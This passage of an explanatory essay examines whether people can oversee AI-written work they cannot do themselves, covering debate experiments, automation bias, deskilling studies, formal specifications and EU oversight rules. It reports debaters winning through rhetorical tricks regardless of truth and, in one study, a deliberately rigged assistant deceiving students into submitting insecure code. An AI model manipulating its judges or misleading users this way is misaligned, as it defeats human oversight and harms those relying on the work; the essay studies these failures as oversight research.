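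Debaters can also win without being right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, faulty logic or extra length. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Of the manipulated debates, the researchers had kept only those that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates might mislead people less.

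The order of speakers seemed to matter more. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side telling the truth spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Among those who explained their decisions, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This suggests that judges might do better if someone told them what to look for, but Liu and colleagues did not test that.

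### Explanations and confidence

An explanation can help someone notice a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output and miss what it doesn't flag. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, for example, when a single adviser contradicted judges who were wrong, 75% of the judges' final answers were right, but when it contradicted judges who were right, 51% were wrong.

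People resisted bad arguments more than good ones, but bad arguments still changed about half of the correct answers. Real AI assistants are usually right more often than these advisers, so following them does less harm on average, but that doesn't help when a particular answer is wrong. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people agreed more with stronger AI advisers, even though each adviser argued for an assigned side. The stronger advisers therefore made people less accurate.

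Giving people time to check an AI's answers may not be enough to stop them from trusting wrong ones. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers grew more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. This happened even in a group paid $15 for each correct answer. The freelancers may have found support for one true statement in the AI's explanation and taken it as support for the conclusion.

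How much a human judge adds also depends on the judge's skill. Recchia and colleagues describe a review of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. The combination usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but it usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. An untrained judge who overrules a good AI may remove more right answers than wrong ones.

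A confidence display could help people choose which answers to check, but only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested an AI that predicted the results of A/B tests and declined to answer when it was unsure. It answered about half the questions, and on those its agreement with the real results was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.03 to 0.56.

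Fifteen people with at least two years' experience of running A/B tests were right 48.5% of the time on the same set of questions, and only 49.3% of the time when they were highly confident. On this task, the AI's decision to answer was a better sign that an answer was right than a practitioner's confidence was. The study did not test whether people would use the AI's confidence sensibly. People would also need to know that the AI's confidence was reliable on their kind of question, since a score that works for A/B tests may not work for booking pages.

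People's confidence can also help show which of their judgements to trust. In Carro and colleagues' debates, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A company could accept the high-confidence judgements and send the rest to a specialist, though about a quarter of those it accepted would still be wrong.

### Reading a translation backwards

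Back-translation can help users judge a translation into a language they don't know. A program translates the text back into the user's own language, and the user compares the result with the original. This was one of the aids that improved decisions in Ki and colleagues' experiment with Spanish health messages.

Back-translation can hide a mistake as well as reveal one. A program might translate "Take once a day" as "Tome once al día", but "once" is Spanish for eleven. A second program, translating this back, might treat "once" as English and return the original sentence. It could also mistranslate a correct Spanish sentence and cause a false alarm. The user has to decide whether a difference matters and, when there is none, trust the second program.

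People can also look up individual words. In one question, Recchia and colleagues asked for the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The translations differed only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. A person with a dictionary could find out which word means weeping and which means crying out. They could then choose between the translations, but they couldn't tell whether the rest of the sentence was right.

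A quality estimate is a score that a program gives a translation without a correct version to compare it with. The invented figures below show what a good estimate could add if 20 of 100 translations were unsafe. The comparison uses the error rates of Ki and colleagues' unaided participants.

| | Unaided participants | Invented quality estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe translations flagged | 51% | 80% |
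| Safe translations flagged | 27% | 20% |
| Translations sent | 68 | 68 |
| Unsafe translations sent | 10 | 4 |

For the same number of messages sent, using the estimate lets through fewer than half as many unsafe ones as the other method. Users can benefit from the estimate without knowing Spanish, but they need to know how often it is wrong for their language and type of text, and what score is high enough for a health warning.

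### Proving that the work is right

Tests check particular cases, while a proof can cover every case. If an AI writes a proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to read the proof to know that it is valid.

Someone does have to read the statement that it proves. Take the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function, written ζ, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In ordinary mathematical language, it says:

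For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Without the exception for −2, −4, −6 and so on, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0. If someone added a condition that no number can meet, the statement would be automatically true but worthless, and Lean would still accept a proof of it. So although mathematicians have had since 1859 to agree on what the statement should mean, they still have to check that the Lean version, including its definitions, matches that meaning.

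Nobody has written such a statement for the salon's booking page. The owner might suggest this rule: "Whenever the server sends a customer's record, the person who asked for it is logged in as that customer." A proof that the page always obeys this rule would rule out all 249,500 forbidden combinations of reader and record. But the owner would need to notice that the rule also stops the owner from seeing the bookings, and that it doesn't cover reminder emails sent to the wrong address.

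*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people can check a specification. The 62 participants read sets of rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. They had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, whether some plans could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the rules. The rules were in temporal logic, a language for stating what must always be true or must happen eventually. Participants saw them as formulas, in plain English or as a decision tree.

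People were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to call the rules valid and often missed cases where a team could follow them and still lose. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. For example, rules that require a player to fetch the flag and bring it home allow a safe route, but may also allow one that leads straight into an opponent.

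Participants preferred the English version, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. Familiarity with formal logic helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when wrong as when right. The participants had answered practice questions with feedback, but the task was probably still new to all of them. Real engineers could also use other tools. Even so, translating a specification into ordinary language is not enough to make people good at checking it.

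Asking people about examples might be more promising. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program for users who know how a robot should behave but cannot write the rules in temporal logic. The program shows the user possible sequences of events, and the user labels each as acceptable or not. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it, so the program can narrow down millions of them.

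In the same way, a program could ask the salon owner whether a stranger may open a customer's booking and whether a staff member may. The owner could answer both questions from knowing how the salon runs. The example run in the paper used a simulated user who knew the right specification, so it does not show how well real people would do. The program also needs to have the right rule among its candidates.

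### What people still have to judge

The table shows what each aid could do for the salon owner and what somebody would still have to decide.

| Aid | What the owner no longer has to do | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard security instructions | Think of each security rule | Whether the AI obeyed them |
| Scanner or AI reviewer | Search the code | Which warnings are real and how much it misses |
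| Critique or debate | Find the arguments | Which argument is right |
| Explanation | Work out the AI's reasoning | Whether the reasoning is sound |
| Confidence score or quality estimate | Check every item | Whether the score is reliable for this kind of work |
| Back-translation | Read the other language | Whether a difference matters and the second translation is accurate |
| Formal proof | Test every case or follow the proof | Whether the specification says everything that matters |

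Formal proof comes closest to removing the need for the skill, because the owner no longer has to judge the reasoning, but someone still needs the skill to write the specification. Standard security instructions shift much of the work to the specialist who wrote them, while scanners, AI reviewers and scores shift it to whoever chooses the checker. Explanations and debate leave more of the work to the owner, who still has to decide what to believe.

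An owner can choose a checker without being able to do its job, if somebody has measured how well it works. Suppose a specialist prepares 20 programs with confirmed faults and 20 sound ones, and an AI reviewer flags 18 of the faulty programs and 3 of the sound ones. The owner can compare those results with another reviewer's without reading any code. Everyone who uses the reviewer can rely on the same set of programs, but the specialist will need to prepare new ones when the AI systems that write the code start making different mistakes.

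## Can people learn to check work they have never done?

A specialist can measure how well an AI reviewer works, but someone must first acquire that expertise. Programmers have mostly learned to find faults while writing their own programs, and AI now does much of that writing. Beginners who leave the writing to AI may never learn to check it, unless people can learn to check work without first learning to produce it.

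### Losing a skill, never gaining it and learning it wrongly

Medical educators distinguish three ways AI could leave a doctor less able to work alone. Deskilling means losing a skill through disuse. Never-skilling means failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. Mis-skilling means learning a skill incorrectly, for example by picking up the AI's mistakes. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the physicians Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol with introducing the three terms together.

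A programmer who stops reading code can lose the skill of spotting faults in it, and a student who has AI do every exercise never gains that skill. Another student might learn a wrong test from an AI, such as that a login is secure if the right password works. That student could approve a login that accepts any password, and feel surer about it than someone who had learned nothing.

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which medical students made less accurate diagnoses with misleading AI explanations than with no explanation. Their confidence also stopped matching their accuracy. The effect would become mis-skilling if the students kept using the faulty reasoning after the AI was gone.

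None of these terms quite fits the salon owner. Without AI, the owner would probably have hired a programmer rather than learned to program. Never-skilling is more of a concern for beginners who would otherwise have become the programmers that salon owners hire.

### Doctors who used AI and then worked without it

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI in these studies marks suspicious areas on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the centres began using AI, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations in the three months after.

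The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused it.

A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. Once adjusted for differences between patients, their rate after using AI was no real improvement on their rate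 before. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in either direction.

Even if AI caused the whole fall in Poland, the result would show only that people can get worse at something they could already do. Those doctors knew what an adenoma looks like and might recover with practice. Someone who never learned has no skill to lose, but AI could keep them from learning or help them learn. To find out which, researchers need to train some beginners with AI and others without it, then test them all without AI.

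In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three doctors who trained with AI with three who trained without it. Each did at least 500 supervised procedures. In their first 1,000 examinations on their own, the doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others found them in 30.3%.

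The study had 6,000 patients but only six doctors, and nobody had assigned the doctors to their groups at random. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If doctors' rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, two random groups of three doctors would differ by at least as much as these two did about 30% of the time. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI improved the training. But the AI-trained group comfortably exceeded the recommended minimum of 25%, so training with AI does not necessarily prevent people from learning to work without it.

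### Learning a programming tool with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the most relevant experiment on code, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write complete solutions.

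Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which Shen and Tamkin chose because people need these skills to oversee AI-written code. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the average scores as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group had finished the earlier coding task about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

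The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned to debug by running into errors and fixing them. The typical participant without AI encountered three errors, compared with one in the AI group. This explanation is plausible, but they had not planned to compare types of question.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used it.

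| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it take over the writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check or fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
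| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The lowest scorers repeatedly asked the AI to find and fix problems, much as Karpathy did when he pasted error messages back in without comment. The highest scorers also let the AI write the code, but then questioned it until they understood the result. They seem to have learned by studying finished work, which is encouraging because it suggests that checking might be taught directly. But there were only two of them, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who were already better at learning may have asked better questions.

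All the participants could already program, and more than half had at least seven years' experience. They were learning a new tool, but they already knew how to look for bugs. The experiment therefore can't show how much someone who has never programmed would learn, with or without AI.

### Later experiments, including some that found gains

Several other experiments have tested people without AI after they practised with it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised maths with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam. Another group, whose version gave hints instead of solutions, did 127% better during practice and no detectably worse in the exam.

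*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks including maths and reading comprehension. After using AI, people did worse without it and were more likely to give up. According to Fan, the harm was concentrated among those who had asked the AI for solutions.

By contrast, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a gain. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on an unaided test straight afterwards. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, though a gap that size could be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes also collected 14 other experiments, which showed an average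 gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Participants' different goals may explain some of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly for their results. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. Someone who only wants a working booking page is more like those programmers. How people used the AI seems to matter too. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students who used it for explanations were still ahead a week later, while those who had it write for them were not. However, only 9% of the AI users were in the second group.

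Working through errors may help even when AI is available. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), 54 people learned to program algorithms with one of three AI systems. The group whose system included a workbench for running and debugging code improved most on new problems a week later. Everyone had AI, so the trial cannot show whether people would have learned more without it.

Most of these experiments tested whether people could solve a problem or remember a subject, not whether they could tell good AI work from bad. A trial described in AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* comes closer, because its plan has junior and expert lawyers critique existing drafts and write their own, with and without AI, and repeat the tasks three months later. Contractor and Reyes report that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.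 Perhaps the senior lawyers learned more because they could already tell which of the AI's suggestions were good.

### Teaching people to find faults

Doctors learn to find adenomas without ever having made one. The intelligence analysts who got better at recognising AI-generated images did not need to learn how to generate them. So people can learn to make some judgements without learning a craft, at least when a teacher can show them what to look for.

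Older studies on text and statistics had similar results. In 2010 Steve Sheng and colleagues reported that training materials made people 40% less likely to enter their details on fake websites in a role-playing test. Some of the materials also made people slightly less willing to click on genuine links, so part of the improvement may have come from greater suspicion rather than better judgement. In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett found that a short lesson on why small samples are unreliable led people to apply the idea to everyday problems. A manager who had taken this lesson might question a sales forecast that the AI had tested on only five or six weeks of data, but the lesson would not help them notice that the AI had used the wrong column of the spreadsheet.

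Direct teaching has also worked for code, in children who were learning to program. In 1988 David Klahr and Sharon Carver described teaching children a step-by-step method for finding bugs in Logo, a programming language for beginners. The children got better at debugging, and also at correcting faulty written instructions that had nothing to do with computers. But because they were learning to write Logo programs at the same time, the study doesn't show whether the debugging lessons would have been enough on their own.

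Some methods of checking need no programming. Suppose the salon lets customers cancel up to 24 hours before an appointment. Software testers learn to try the limit itself and the values just on either side of it, because programmers often write "more than" where they meant "at least". The owner could try to cancel 24 hours and one minute ahead, exactly 24 hours ahead, and 23 hours and 59 minutes ahead. The page should accept the first two and refuse the third. Anyone can learn this method in a few minutes and use it on other limits, such as the maximum length of a name. But it would not lead the owner to check whether strangers can read the customers' records.

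General advice to think critically may achieve less than a specific method. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which some of the 329 students received feedback telling them what to change and others received questions meant to make them reflect. The odds that students revised their work were nearly three times as high with the specific feedback. Students who got both the feedback and the questions revised most often.

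### People who judge for a living

Software testers, auditors and editors spend their careers judging other people's work. Of the three, testers come closest to judging work they have never done themselves. The basic certificate of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board doesn't require programming experience, and many testers compare what a program does with its specification without reading the code. Others write automated tests, which requires programming.

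Auditors usually study accounting first, so they have prepared accounts as exercises even if they have never kept a company's books. They then train under experienced auditors, who review their work. They also learn to look for evidence outside the accounts, such as by asking a bank to confirm a balance directly instead of relying on the company's records.

Many copy-editors learn the job from courses and from senior editors who review their corrections. They don't need to have published anything, but they have all been writing since school. So most people in these occupations have practised making something similar, if only as students, and testers are the main exception.

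These careers do not prove that people must practice making the work before they can check it. Accounting courses may produce good auditors because the students prepare accounts, or because they see many examples with the right answers. People who are poor at spotting mistakes may also leave these occupations early. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to teach one group to make the work and another to judge it, for the same amount of time, and then compare how well each group finds faults.

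### Feedback on insecure code

*Aware but Unprepared* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a later account of the experiment in which nearly all of 61 students submitted insecure code from a rigged assistant. Each student then received a lesson in judging AI code, in the form of a report that pointed out the insecure lines, explained what was wrong with them and revealed the deception.

Only 21 of the 61 students gave answers that the researchers could compare with an earlier survey. The number who distrusted the security of AI code rose from 10 to 15, and the number who cited insecure code or particular vulnerabilities as a reason rose from 7 to 10. The students had just learned that an AI tool had misled them, so greater distrust is not surprising. The researchers did not give them new code to check.

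Distrust had protected few students before the feedback. In the encryption task, 28 of the 31 students who distrusted AI security submitted the insecure code, as did all 30 who were neutral or trusting. If the same proportion of distrustful students avoided the fault after the feedback, five more distrustful students would raise the expected number avoiding it by about 0.5. The reports may have taught students to recognise these particular faults, which would be more useful than distrust, but the survey did not measure that.

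Developers also worry about flaws in AI work but often fail to notice them. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), most of the 14 participants said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. In a coding session with an AI, none mentioned security in their first request, and only two noticed security problems on their own.

### Why experience may not help

Unlike a student who gets a marked report, an untrained judge at work often doesn't find out about a mistake. The invented judge from earlier approved 78 of 100 pieces of AI work, including 14 that were faulty. If three of those 14 visibly fail and the faults in the other 11 stay hidden, the judge finds out about only three of the 14 mistaken approvals.

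| The judge's decision | Items | What the judge finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sound work | 64 | It seems fine |
| Approved faulty work | 14 | 3 items fail, and 11 seem fine |
| Rejected faulty work | 6 | Usually nothing |
| Rejected sound work | 16 | Usually nothing |

75 of the 78 approvals seem to the judge to have turned out well, a success rate of 96%, but the true rate is 82%. Approving another thousand items would make the judge more confident without correcting this impression, because the hidden faults would stay hidden. People cannot improve by approving more work if they never learn which of their approvals were wrong.

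Programmers have this problem with security, even though they get plenty of feedback on whether their code runs. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) asked programmers to complete two security tasks, and they were told that their solutions would be assessed for security. None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without AI, but most participants expressed confidence in theirs. Only four acknowledged that their solution to one task was insecure, and seven did so for the other.

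Colonoscopy has a milder version of the problem. A laboratory can tell doctors whether a growth they removed was an adenoma, but nobody tells them about the growths they overlooked. An AI that marks a growth the trainee has just missed provides some of that missing feedback, which could be one reason the AI-trained doctors did well.

A teacher can provide the missing feedback by giving beginners a mixture of faulty and sound work and telling them after each decision whether they were right. The salon owner could practise this way on 40 booking pages and find out about every missed fault and every false alarm. But the teacher would have to know which pages were faulty, and the owner would mainly learn to recognise the kinds of fault the teacher included.

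## What can a person who only states the goal still oversee?

Besides finding faults, overseeing work means setting the goal, noticing when the work departs from it, judging whether the result is good enough, stepping in when something goes wrong, and answering for the result. The salon owner can do part of each of these five jobs without learning to program.

| Job | What the salon owner can do | What takes craft skill |
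|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Say which services customers can book and how long each takes | Know which technical requirements to add |
| Notice departures | See that the page gives a trim two hours | See that the server sends records to strangers |
| Judge quality | Decide whether the page suits the salon | Decide whether the page is secure |
| Intervene | Take the page offline | Know when to do so, and repair it without adding new faults |
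| Answer for the result | Apologise to customers and compensate them | Explain what went wrong |

Setting the goal depends least on craft skill. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, see no obvious reason for handing work to AI to weaken the ability to set goals, whereas the skill of evaluating results may fade without practice. Users of Claude Code already make most planning decisions, though they can still leave out a requirement they don't know exists.

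Domain knowledge helps most with noticing when something looks unusual. With it, an owner can spot a mistake that produces something odd in their field, such as a two-hour trim or no bookings on a usually busy Saturday, but not a mistake that leaves everything they know about looking normal.

Anyone can stop an AI, but an untrained person may not know when to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that people who approve an agent's actions must judge each one as an expert would, while keeping track of its plan and what it has already done. People who approve one request after another tend to stop paying attention. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says. If an agent asks the salon owner for permission to change the database's access rules, the owner can click yes or no but has little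 basis for choosing.

### People have always bought work they could not judge

One response is that people have long relied on work they cannot judge. Patients cannot judge surgery, and most house buyers cannot tell whether a roof will last. They wait to see how the work turns out, claim on a warranty, choose a licensed supplier, ask about reputation or pay for an independent inspection. Rules about quality can also protect them, as in Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory market. On this view, the salon owner does not need to understand code, just as an airline passenger does not need to understand engines.

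That is a reasonable reply, but most of these protections depend on people who know the craft. Anyone can wait for the outcome, but some faults never become visible, and those that do can be hard to trace. For example, a customer who starts getting scam calls is unlikely to connect them to a haircut booked in March.

Warranties have a similar weakness. Suppose an AI company promises to pay $1,000 for each fault in the work it supplies, and only 3 of 14 faults are ever found. The company pays $3,000 instead of $14,000, so the warranty gives it little reason to prevent the other 11. Even when a fault is found, the company may blame the owner's instructions, and the two sides would probably need a programmer to settle the dispute.

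Licences rely on practitioners to set and mark the exams. Reputation can rest on ordinary customers' opinions, which can show whether a page is easy to use. But a thousand satisfied salon owners who have never looked for a data leak provide little evidence that there isn't one. An owner would learn more from an independent inspection, which of the three depends most directly on a practitioner.

People who commission work they cannot judge mostly rely on someone else who can. A human programmer checks code while writing it, and the customer can hire another programmer to inspect it afterwards. If an AI writes the code, the inspector may be the only programmer involved, and most code inspectors learned by writing code.

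If practitioners become scarce, inspections could become slower and more expensive, and tests could go out of date. But higher fees might attract more people to the work, AI could help each inspector check more, and one good set of tests can serve thousands of customers.

Academic conferences show how checking can fall behind the volume of work. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) report that submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose by 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled in the first year of a rule requiring some participants to review. But the number of area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help reach decisions, grew by only 32%, so submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

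### Oversight in name only

Critics of human oversight argue that putting an unqualified person in charge can be worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

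Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An official can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by approving everything the algorithm recommends. Officials with real discretion may use it badly. Police in London, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number held in jail. The policies that call for meaningful oversight do not define it precisely.

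According to Green, such policies can also do harm by making people feel safe about a flawed system and letting its maker blame whoever signed off on its decisions. The salon owner could be blamed in a similar way. AI companies routinely tell users to check their systems' output, so after a data leak a company could say it had warned the owner.

Green's evidence concerns algorithms that make predictions, not AI that writes code. Many of the people involved were professionals with domain knowledge, so an untrained judge would probably do no better. There are exceptions, such as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

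Professional skill only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but they too made more mistakes.

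Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising an AI takes away the practice needed to supervise it well. They add that beginners may never acquire the skill. Margondai and colleagues consider the evidence for such losses unsettled. They contrast the disputed fall in Polish doctors' detection rates with reviews of classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But those students were still being taught the subject, unlike the salon owner.

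Not all of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues recommend would help the owner. Regular work without AI maintains a skill only if the person already has it. Planting known errors in the AI's work could reveal that the owner misses them. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that overseers have the expertise to evaluate the work and not benefit from approving it, which would disqualify the owner on both counts.

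The arguments for commissioning and against nominal oversight are compatible. House buyers don't need to understand roofs if their surveyor does, but their signature on the contract isn't evidence that the roof is sound. Green proposes requiring government agencies to show that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

### When a good checker fails

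Gan and Gan used a mathematical model to study how human skill changes as an automatic checker improves.

In the model, an organisation looks for a particular kind of error and wrongly flags 5% of sound items. Its ability to detect errors comes from three sources, which add together:

d′² = 0.25 + human skill + the checker's contribution

The 0.25 is the level that people can manage without training for the task. Skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice or training. The organisation spends the amount that minimises its total cost, including the harm from errors it misses.

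A better checker makes human skill less valuable while it is working. In Gan and Gan's model, 5.12 units of skill raise detection from 47% to 87% with the weakest of the three checkers, but only from 99.1% to 99.9% with the strongest. An organisation with the strongest checker therefore has little reason to maintain that much skill, and in the model it keeps only 0.48 units. The table shows what happens when the checker stops working after a long period without trouble.

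| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human skill kept | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model whose settings Gan and Gan chose for illustration, not from measurements of real organisations. The organisation with the strongest checker is acting reasonably, because over the long run it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest. But during interruptions it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%, which matters if errors made at those times are especially harmful.

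Organisations keep even less skill when other people bear most of the harm. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails. A company that sells booking pages could be in this position, because a leak mostly harms the salon and its customers.

The model also assumes that the organisation notices when its checker fails. But a checker may keep approving work while missing a new kind of fault. Gan and Gan suggest testing it regularly on fresh cases, including some with planted errors, but somebody has to know enough to prepare those cases.

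### Starting with no skill

The organisations in the table recover because training takes effect in the next period. Gan and Gan also consider slower training. Suppose an organisation needs 1 unit of skill to meet its standard, loses 10% of its skill each period, and must wait four periods for new training to help. It then needs 1.372 units when the checker fails, because 1.372 × 0.9³ is about 1. The last two rows below extend their example to an organisation that starts with no skill.

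| Skill available | At failure | 1 period later | 2 periods later | 3 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with 1 unit | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Starts with 1.372 units | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Starts with none and begins training at failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts with none but began training two periods earlier | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

An untrained organisation has nobody able to check its first four decisions after the failure, however much it then spends on training. If a period is six months, that gap lasts two years. Starting training earlier shortens the gap, but the training does not help until it is complete.

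Becoming more suspicious doesn't make up for the missing skill. In the model, people with no training for the task and no checker detect about 13% of errors when they flag 5% of sound items, and about 37% when they flag 20%.

Gan and Gan point out that an organisation may not need a reserve of skill if it can safely delay the decision, suspend the service or bring in an expert in time. The salon owner can take the page down and accept bookings by phone. This works only if the owner learns of the problem before it does lasting harm.

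### What the rules require

Some laws require overseers to be competent. The European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The current text of *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

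Organisations that use high-risk systems have duties too. The European Commission's *Article 26* states that they must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must suspend a system if they have reason to think it poses a risk of the kind the Act defines.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products covered by other EU safety laws. It also softens a general duty on employers, who no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI but must take measures to support their learning.

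Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. It is also unclear how regulators will check competence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does too little about how a system's design and setting can cause automation bias. A salon's booking page would not normally count as high-risk, so the Act's oversight articles would not require anyone to be able to check it.

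Nuclear power and aviation have more precise rules. US federal regulations (eCFR) require reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status. Gan and Gan add that operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming, and that all operators take an annual operating test.

US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. The eCFR's *Pilot qualification* allows them to do these in an approved simulator. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* explains that a pilot who misses the minimum must requalify under supervision. The requalification exercises include an engine failure during take-off and an instrument approach in the worst permitted conditions.

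These minimums maintain skills that people already have. Three landings every 90 days would not teach a passenger to fly. Regulators also need to know how much relevant practice trained pilots get. The Federal Aviation Administration encouraged more flying by hand in 2013, but a government audit in 2016 found that the agency was not well equipped to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

Margondai and colleagues recommend that oversight rules require overseers to meet a performance standard, such as detecting a set share of planted errors, instead of merely requiring a person to be present. The salon owner would probably fail such a test for security faults, and would then know to get help.

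### What different arrangements would cost

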